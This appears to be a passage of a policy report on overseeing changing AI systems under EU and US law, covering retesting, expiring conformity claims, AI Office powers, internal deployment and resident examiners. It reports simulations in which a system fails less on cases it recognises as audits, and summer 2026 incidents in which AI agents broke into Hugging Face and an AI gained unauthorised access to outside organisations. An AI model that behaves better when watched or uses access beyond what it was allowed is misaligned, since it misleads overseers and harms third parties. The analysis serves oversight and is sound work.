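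Some changes matter to users even if the system remains within its limits. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) points out that people learn from experience when to trust a system, and an update can make that experience misleading. A nurse may have learned that the alert tends to overreact to fever. If the vendor corrects this in an update without telling anybody, she may dismiss an alert that she should now take seriously. But if the vendor announced every small change, nurses would soon stop reading the notices, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold for disclosure that is lower than the one for a new assessment.

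After the retest, the hospital can keep the alert, switch it off, return to the previous version if the vendor still supports it, or use the alert only for the patients in whom it still works well.

Withdrawal has a downside too, because people or another system must take over the work. Suppose the model that drafts discharge letters now makes a serious mistake in 8% of them, while doctors make one in 1%. Withdrawing the model prevents seven serious mistakes per 100 letters but takes up the doctors' time. By deVadoss's reasoning, the hospital is better off keeping the model if the burden of writing one letter by hand is greater than 7% of the harm done by one serious mistake. A regulator who counts only the model's mistakes will favour withdrawal however much work it creates for doctors. This calculation treats every serious mistake as equally harmful, so it is no help when a single mistake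 could kill somebody.

### How EU law treats changes

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment for a "substantial modification". Article 3(23), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

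Article 43(4), in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires the new assessment even if only the current deployer will keep using the modified system. It exempts systems that continue to learn after release if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The definition of a substantial modification also excludes planned changes to systems that don't learn on the ward, such as an alert that the vendor retrains in its own offices and ships as a new version. Schnurr considers a routine recalibration under a declared plan unlikely to be a substantial modification.

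Many other cases are unclear. Schnurr asks what happens when an employer uses the vendor's own settings page to change how a hiring program weighs candidates, or when a vendor replaces the language model underneath it. Recital 128, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, lists a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. Whether a change counts as substantial matters to deployers because anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's legal duties. If a new assessment is needed, the manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not affect, under the EU's general guide to its product rules. Schnurr expects this guide to inform how regulators interpret the Act.

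The Act also requires monitoring between assessments. Under Article 72, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, a provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, and check that the system still complies. Medical device providers can add this to the monitoring that device law already requires. Under the European Commission's *Recital 155*, monitoring should also cover the system's interactions with other AI systems, where relevant. This is the right way to handle Schnurr's ward example, though it would work only if the first vendor knew that the ward system used its scores.

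The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

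For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law, and device law governs the reporting of deaths and injuries. A sepsis alert's failure to flag a dying patient would therefore normally be reported under device law. Reporting under either set of rules is a poor way to detect a slow decline in performance. The five extra missed cases in the example above might each look like an ordinary late diagnosis, and the provider cannot report them if nobody connects them to the alert.

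### The American plan, and one update under both laws

The FDA's predetermined change control plan is the American counterpart to the EU's exemption for planned changes. Under the agency's guidance, which Mirto and colleagues note is now final, a plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining and testing the device, and releasing the update, with the results that each change has to achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. Ferrario and Hatherley describe earlier proposals that had only the first two parts. The third is useful because it makes the manufacturer consider at the start how several changes that look harmless might combine to cause harm.

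Suppose the vendor's plan allows it to retrain the sepsis alert each year with the same eight inputs. The protocol requires a sensitivity of at least 88% overall and at least 85% among patients over 80. After the vendor retrains the alert, tests show that overall sensitivity has risen from 90% to 92%, but sensitivity among patients over 80 has fallen from 88% to 82%.

In the United States, the vendor cannot release this version under the plan. It can retrain the alert again until the alert meets both limits, or ask the FDA to review the change separately. If this version had met both limits, the vendor could have released it without a new submission. The vendor could not have used the plan to start selling the alert for children, because changes under the plan have to keep the device within its intended use.

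The EU result would probably be similar if the vendor had put the same limits in its technical documentation. The update would exceed what the vendor had planned, and the lower sensitivity in older patients would probably affect compliance with the Act's accuracy requirement, so the vendor would need a new assessment of the affected parts. An update within both limits would not need a new assessment, but a version for children would, because its intended purpose would be different.

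The laws differ more in who checks the limits. An FDA reviewer reads the American plan before the manufacturer can use it. In Europe, a notified body would probably do the same for the sepsis alert, but providers that assess themselves approve their own limits. Schnurr observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A provider that planned for "periodic retraining to maintain performance" could describe almost any update as foreseen. The Commission could reduce this problem by requiring numerical limits and a comparison with the originally assessed version. It could do so in the template for monitoring plans that *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires it to publish by September 2027.

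Both designs depend on somebody noticing a change in the provider's system, so a hospital could replace its laboratory machine without triggering a retest.

### A claim with an expiry date

In October 2026, deVadoss proposed replacing the usual yes-or-no finding of conformity with a narrower claim. For the letter-drafting model, the claim might be that a particular configuration, used for specified kinds of patients in specified proportions, makes a serious mistake in fewer than 5% of letters. An audit of 400 letters would support this with 97.5% confidence if it found no more than 11 serious mistakes. The claim would expire after 10,000 letters, or sooner if anybody changed the configuration or the monitoring raised an alarm. Doctors would then write the letters themselves until the model passed a new audit.

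deVadoss tested the idea in simulations and found several ways to cheat. A deployer can declare an easier mix of cases than it really has. Where the true failure rate was above 5%, deployers who did this without any penalty got a pass about 46% of the time, compared with 0.2% for those who declared the mix honestly. A penalty based on the difference between the declared and the actual mix removed nearly all of the advantage.

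A model may also recognise the audit. In another simulation, a system failed in 6% of real cases but in only 2.4% of cases it recognised as tests. If it recognised every test, it passed the audit 74% of the time. deVadoss proposes a sealed audit. Before the period begins, the auditor randomly chooses which real cases to check and publishes a coded record of the choice, which nobody can read or alter. The auditor reveals the choice only afterwards, so the system can't behave better on the chosen cases. This reduced the chance of a wrong pass to 0.2%. A sealed audit seems well suited to re-validation, since the deployer already has real cases. But the system must not be able to detect the checking, and somebody other than the deployer has to judge the outcomes.

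Repeated audits are harder to get right. In simulations of 24 audits, one for each monthly update over two years, some versions had a failure rate exactly at the limit and should not have passed. When the auditor used the same test every time, at least one such version passed in 23% of the simulations. Making each test stricter than the last reduced this to 1%, but only 21% of the acceptable versions passed. A third method passed 92% of the acceptable versions and kept the share of wrong passes low, but at least one wrong pass occurred in a third of the simulations. A regulator would have to choose between making any wrong pass very unlikely and passing most of the acceptable versions.

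An overall pass can also hide harm to a small group. If 1% of patients have a failure rate of 15% and the rest have 2%, the system passes the audit of 400 cases 85% of the time. An auditor sampling at random would need about 31,200 cases to show that the system is acceptable for the small group as well. Deliberately selecting extra patients from that group would require far fewer cases.

All these results come from simulations, and deVadoss tested no real AI system. Under Article 44 of the EU's AI Act, a notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for AI in products with their own safety laws and four years for other high-risk systems. deVadoss's criticism that the Act's conformity assessment has no expiry is therefore wrong for systems with these certificates, but it does apply to providers that assess themselves, because they get no certificate that could expire.

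Expiry seems the more useful half of the proposal. Systems usually stay in use until somebody finds a reason to stop them, and expiry reverses that default. deVadoss compares it with an aircraft's airworthiness certificate, which remains valid only while the owner keeps up the required maintenance. Anyone who used a system after its claim had expired would also find it harder to argue in court that they had been careful. However, a hospital could lose a useful alert because nobody had time to retest it. A short grace period would help, provided there is no sign of trouble.

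The confidence level is also useful, but easy to misunderstand. It accounts only for chance in which cases the auditor checked. It does not mean the model has a 97.5% chance of still working after the hospital opens a new ward.

### Who should do each step

No single party has the information needed for all six steps, since the developer knows what it changed and the deployer knows what has happened on its wards. An outside party has less incentive than either of them to call a change minor.

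| Step | Developer | Deployer | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Supplies version details and announces changes | Records its settings, patients and procedures | Checks that the record is complete enough to repeat the test |
| Triggers | Proposes limits for its updates | Lists changes in its own setting that need a review | Approves the limits and the expiry date in advance |
| Monitoring | Combines results and incidents from all customers | Confirms outcomes and records how much it uses the system | Rechecks a random sample |
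| Whether a change matters | Compares the update with the validated version | Judges the effect on its own patients and staff | Reviews the decision if a mistake could cause severe harm |
| Retest | Runs the fixed tests before release | Tests the update silently on its own patients | Repeats the most important tests |
| Continue, restrict or withdraw | Can restore the old version for every customer | Decides for its own site | Reports whether the evidence supports the decision |

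Outsiders don't need to take part in every update. For a sepsis alert, an outsider should approve the limits once, check a sample of the updates, and look closely at any change that the developer or hospital has classed as minor because it falls just below a limit. A developer has a reason to avoid a retest that might delay its update, and a hospital that has paid for the alert and trained its nurses to use it may be reluctant to retest too.

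A small clinic can hand most of its part of the work to a shared service, but it still has to tell the service when it buys a new laboratory machine, because nobody else will know.

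## What powers and capacity regulators need

A hospital can hand most of its testing to a shared service, and a developer can invite outsiders to examine its models. But some parts of controlling AI require authority over people who have not agreed to it, and only legislators, regulators and courts have that authority.

### Making the rules and enforcing them

Legislators decide which companies and systems a law covers, how heavy the penalties can be, and how much risk is acceptable. Deciding how much risk is acceptable can mean deciding how many deaths to accept, which is a political choice that regulators aren't elected to make. Regulators fill in the details, choose who may carry out official evaluations, and deal with individual companies. They need to be able to order recalls themselves, because asking parliament each time would be too slow.

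| Task | Who does it | EU example | What a private evaluator can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide who is covered | Legislators | The AI Act lists high-risk uses, such as hiring | Evidence of which uses cause harm |
| Decide how much risk is acceptable | Legislators | The Act asks for an "appropriate" level of accuracy | Estimates of the risk |
| Set maximum penalties | Legislators | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches | Nothing |
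| Turn requirements into standards | Regulators, with standards bodies | The Commission asks European standards organisations to write them | Test methods |
| Designate evaluators | Regulators | National authorities designate notified bodies | An application to become one |
| Demand evidence | Regulators | Article 91 | A request that the company can refuse |
| Investigate and test | Regulators | Article 92 | Tests on the regulator's behalf |
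| Restrict or recall a product | Regulators and courts | Article 93 | A recommendation |

A private evaluator gets its authority from a contract, which binds only the company that signs it. It cannot examine a company that declines to hire it, order a hospital to switch off an alert, or make competing developers report their incidents. It also cannot decide who is fit to be an evaluator, because it has an interest in the outcome. A government can hire private experts for much of the technical work, but it still has to issue the orders.

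The EU's legislators left much of the decision about acceptable risk to others. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the code of practice for general-purpose models lets companies define their own risk levels and criteria for accepting a risk. An official who thinks a company accepts too much risk therefore can't cite a numerical limit set by the legislature.

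### The AI Office's three powers

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for them since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity.

Regulators first need the power to demand information. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The Commission must state the purpose of its request, set a deadline, and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers.

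The second power is to evaluate a model. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission do this when the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that could affect the whole EU. The Act's scientific panel can prompt an investigation by raising an alert, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

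The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to be given access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, along with every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which the provider could otherwise use to collect the test questions and train its next model on them. As written, the regulation allows much more access than OpenAI has agreed to give its four assessors.

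When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and any contracts they have had with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract counts against an expert but does not automatically disqualify them. Applied strictly, the test could exclude several of the organisations now embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI, and few others have experience of this work.

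The third power is to require action. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph estimates that a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for a company like Alphabet.

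In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, and the Commission must have made a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. The American government switched off Fable 5 in June without publishing any finding, so the European power is at least easier to challenge.

### What the AI Office has done so far

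The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that about ten developers of the most advanced models got questions about safety and about 20 companies got questions about copyright and training data. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she said the Commission also sent guidelines on carrying out an external evaluation. The guidelines are a useful step because the code of practice is vague about evaluators' access.

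The European Commission titled its requests under the EU AI Act "Simple request for information", which could mislead a company's lawyers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system, but Article 91 obliges the provider of a general-purpose model to answer.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the EU AI Office sent written requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an incident in which Anthropic's AI gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

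In October the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the requests had already forced companies to hand over information, but he declined to give details, so outsiders cannot tell how much the office has learned. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP article in The New Indian Express, also reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the American export orders, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again. European law cannot solve this problem. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), but they will be of little use for models that another government keeps out of Europe.

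The slow start is not necessarily a bad sign. Christoph compares the AI Act with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months. The early cases produced no fines in the first year, but platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and following up.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

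The AI Office got its powers over general-purpose models on schedule, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the duties for high-risk systems. The start date for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

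The regulation attributes the delay to missing standards and late preparations by national governments. Without finished standards, a vendor of hiring software would have had to guess in August 2026 how to measure accuracy, and perhaps redo the work when the standard appeared.

Most EU governments were late in naming the authorities that the system depends on. Each country had until 2 August 2025 to name a notifying authority, which designates the country's notified bodies, and another authority to supervise the market. A country without a notifying authority cannot designate any notified bodies. By 17 June 2026, only nine of the 27 countries had named both authorities, according to the tracking site artificialintelligenceact.eu. Twelve had made partial progress, and six had named neither.

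The regulation lets bodies that already certify products such as medical devices assess the AI in them, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This helps manufacturers who want an early assessment. But the permission ends in January 2028, and the certifiers will need designation under the AI Act before the rules for those products apply about six months later.

The shortage of notified bodies explains only part of the delay. Vendors of hiring software assess their own products, so missing standards better explain the delay to the rules on hiring.

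Supporters of the delay argue that keeping the original date would have greatly increased companies' costs while the instructions for complying were still unfinished. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, called for a pause in applying the Act "until we better understand the drawbacks". Verfassungsblog (2026), which quotes him, treats the amendments as part of a deregulation agenda.

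Other critics think the amendments failed to achieve their own aims. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU gave itself more time instead of fixing this. An academic commentary from Jean Monnet Saar objects to highly technical changes to a law not yet fully in force, which even specialists struggle to interpret. The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group, suspects that the attempt to simplify the rules made them more complicated.

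By the summer of 2026 a delay was probably unavoidable, because enforcing the rules would have punished companies for guessing wrong about unfinished standards. But the delay was largely a failure of public administration, and because of it job applicants will wait 16 months longer for protection from bad hiring software.

If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a hiring program to a private employer before December 2027, it can keep selling the same version after that date without meeting the new requirements. The exemption ends only when the vendor significantly changes the design. Vendors therefore have a reason to release a product early and then avoid major design changes, even ones that would make it fairer.

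### Models in use before release

Many legal duties begin when a company puts a product on the market. Frontier developers often use their strongest models internally before that, with fewer safeguards than customers get and sometimes with permission to change code or start training runs. Kwon and Casper compared how this internal use is handled in the EU's rules, two state laws and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a federal proposal for compulsory testing by the Department of Energy.

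| Law or bill | Whether it reaches internal use | What officials would learn | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for a company's "own use" | The company's general safety framework and serious incidents | Detailed reports on a model are due only when it goes on the market |
| California SB 53 | Yes, explicitly | A confidential risk summary every quarter; most critical incidents within 15 days | No definition of the "extensive" internal use that calls for a review; no register of developers |
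| New York RAISE Act | Yes, explicitly | Similar summaries; most critical incidents within 72 hours; a register of developers | The same undefined term; no protection for whistleblowers; only models with a link to New York |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Partly | Code, training data and weights, if officials ask for them | The ban on unapproved release cannot touch a model that never leaves the company |

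Even where a law covers internal use, its reporting schedule may be too slow for a model that changes every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that its developer assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be able to do far more. Under the state laws, the company decides which changes are large enough to disclose, so it could call each change minor. The company would eventually submit its quarterly summary, but without the underlying test data, and neither state has an independent way to check the summary.

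Officials also need to know that a model exists before they can ask for information about it. Complaints, journalists and researchers draw attention to products on sale, but a model used only internally may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

Kwon and Casper worked from the texts of the laws in January 2026, before the EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The summer's incidents have since led to a dispute over one of their questions, whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. In Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, say the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Regnier replies that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in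 a way that affects the EU's internal market.

Even if Regnier is right, that power helps only after a company has lost control. Kwon and Casper's reading would let officials act sooner. They argue that the Act's research exemption covers only systems built solely for scientific research, and that a company that uses a model to speed up its commercial work has put it into service. Courts may have to settle this, but legislators could settle it faster by stating that the Act's duties apply to internal use.

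Regulators would still have to define internal use. Kwon and Casper suggest basing the duties on what a model does, such as whether staff rely on it, whether it can reach sensitive systems, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. A limit on the total computing used to run the model would be easier to check, but like other computing thresholds it could miss a dangerous model. The first approach seems better because it follows the danger more closely. A company would also struggle to deny relying on AI if AI writes about 90% of its code, as Anthropic's chief executive said in 2025.

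Employees may be the only people who know that a company has broken such a rule. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous inbox that the AI Office has opened for people who work with model providers. Officials can use it to ask follow-up questions without learning who wrote. An engineer who is afraid to talk to an outside evaluator after OpenAI's dismissals could use the inbox, though anonymity offers less protection when only a few people knew about the problem.

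### Acting before harm and after it

Governments can also wait until harm occurs and then sue. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

A lawsuit has advantages over advance approval. The court examines what has already happened, so nobody has to predict how a new model will behave. Careful developers do not have to wait for approval because of a careless one. The prospect of a judgment also gives every other developer a reason to check its safeguards, including against dangers that no regulator has thought of.

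But a lawsuit cannot undo the break-in, which would matter much more after a worse accident. A lawsuit also needs evidence. California's case is unusually well documented because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, OpenAI wrote a technical report, and METR published its own investigation. If agents had quietly damaged a company that kept poor records, the state might never have known whom to sue.

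Burnat and Davidson (2026) examine how far enforcement depends on evidence in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, an economic model of a vendor and its customer. The vendor chooses how much to spend on reducing harm. In slightly simplified notation, its best choice is

e = (F / k) × (H + Δ),

up to the point where no harm remains. Here e is the reduction in the probability of harm, F is the size of the penalty, and k measures how quickly the cost of safety rises. H is the vendor's exposure through its own documents and the customer's checks, and Δ is its exposure to independent audits. If the vendor controls most of the evidence and nobody else audits it, H and Δ are small, and even a large fine buys little safety.

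In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, a product causes harm with a probability of 60% if the vendor does nothing. When customers find it expensive to switch to a competitor and there are no independent audits, the vendor reduces this to 37%. Making it easier to switch reduces it to 27%, and adding strong audit rights brings it to zero. In all three cases, the vendor provides exactly as much documentation as the rules require. Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they don't show how large the effect would be in a real market.

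The model also allows for liability tied to the harm itself, which gives the vendor a reason to be careful even when auditors can see little. A good system would use both audits and liability, since courts can catch what inspectors miss, and records kept for inspectors can make a later lawsuit possible. Europe is weaker on liability. The EU shelved its plans for AI liability rules, and its revised product liability law compensates only injured people, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other laws.

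With advance powers, an inspector who saw OpenAI's monitoring alert in June could have ordered the company to stop the run, which might have prevented the break-in. But an inspector with less experience than OpenAI's staff might also have let it continue.

### Staff, money and skill

AFP put the AI Office's staff at around 125 in October 2026. Virkkunen told the European Parliament it had more than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That mix seems sensible given the summer's incidents, though the office also has to judge biological and chemical risks.

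The Commission sent its safety questions to about ten developers, so the safety unit has roughly four people per developer. METR has six people at Anthropic alone. Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Benifei also says the office has far too few people.

The office's duties are growing. Under Regulation 2026/1744, it supervises most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It has the powers of a market surveillance authority over these systems, including on-site inspections. The Commission is also responsible for any outside assessment they need before sale. When a national authority asks the office to act, the office has four months to say whether it will. Under the regulation, the Commission should provide adequate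 staff and money, but the text gives no figures.

Central enforcement saves some effort. Christoph notes that relying on separate authorities in 27 countries, some of them short of resources, has slowed enforcement of the EU's data protection law. A single office for frontier models avoids this problem, but if it is understaffed, no other European regulator can take over its work on the models themselves.

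The United States has a similar problem, since its public testing laboratory has a budget of only $10 million a year. Governments can hire outside experts, but an agency also needs enough skill to tell a good evaluation from a bad one. A compulsory levy on developers, like the one proposed to fund private evaluators, could pay for more staff.

### Whether AI developers should have resident examiners

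American bank regulators keep examiners at the largest banks year-round, and Anthropic compared METR's embedded team to these examiners. Kwon and Casper note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also has inspectors on site, with real-time access to monitoring data.

One reason a resident examiner would suit frontier developers is that their models change between official reports. An examiner who reads the monitoring alerts every week does not have to wait for the next quarterly summary or for an incident. Unlike METR, a government examiner would also be there by law, so the company could not end the arrangement after a bad report.

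An examiner who doubts a bank's reserves can use accounting rules that both sides know, but no comparable rules set how much autonomy an internal AI model should have. Bank examiners' findings are also mostly confidential, whereas METR can publish its own. If governments copied the banking model exactly, the public might learn less than it does now.

Resident examiners could grow as close to a company as private evaluators can, so they would need similar safeguards, such as rotation and a waiting period before they could work for the company. They also have to be willing to act on what they find. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that Fed supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

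Staffing is the most immediate obstacle in Europe. Placing six examiners at each of ten developers would take 60 people, more than the AI Office's safety unit had when Virkkunen described it. Most of the leading developers are also in the United States, where European officials could hardly be stationed without American consent. Article 92 gives them access only for particular evaluations, so a permanent presence would probably also need a new law.

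An American programme seems more practical, and could start with two or three resident examiners at each of the few companies with the most capable internal models. The examiners should be able to read monitoring logs and training records, talk to any employee in private, and report to an agency with the power to stop a dangerous run. The agency could publish a yearly account of their findings, without trade secrets. A company that makes a sepsis alert does not need resident examiners, since officials can inspect it when they find cause in its records or its customers' complaints.
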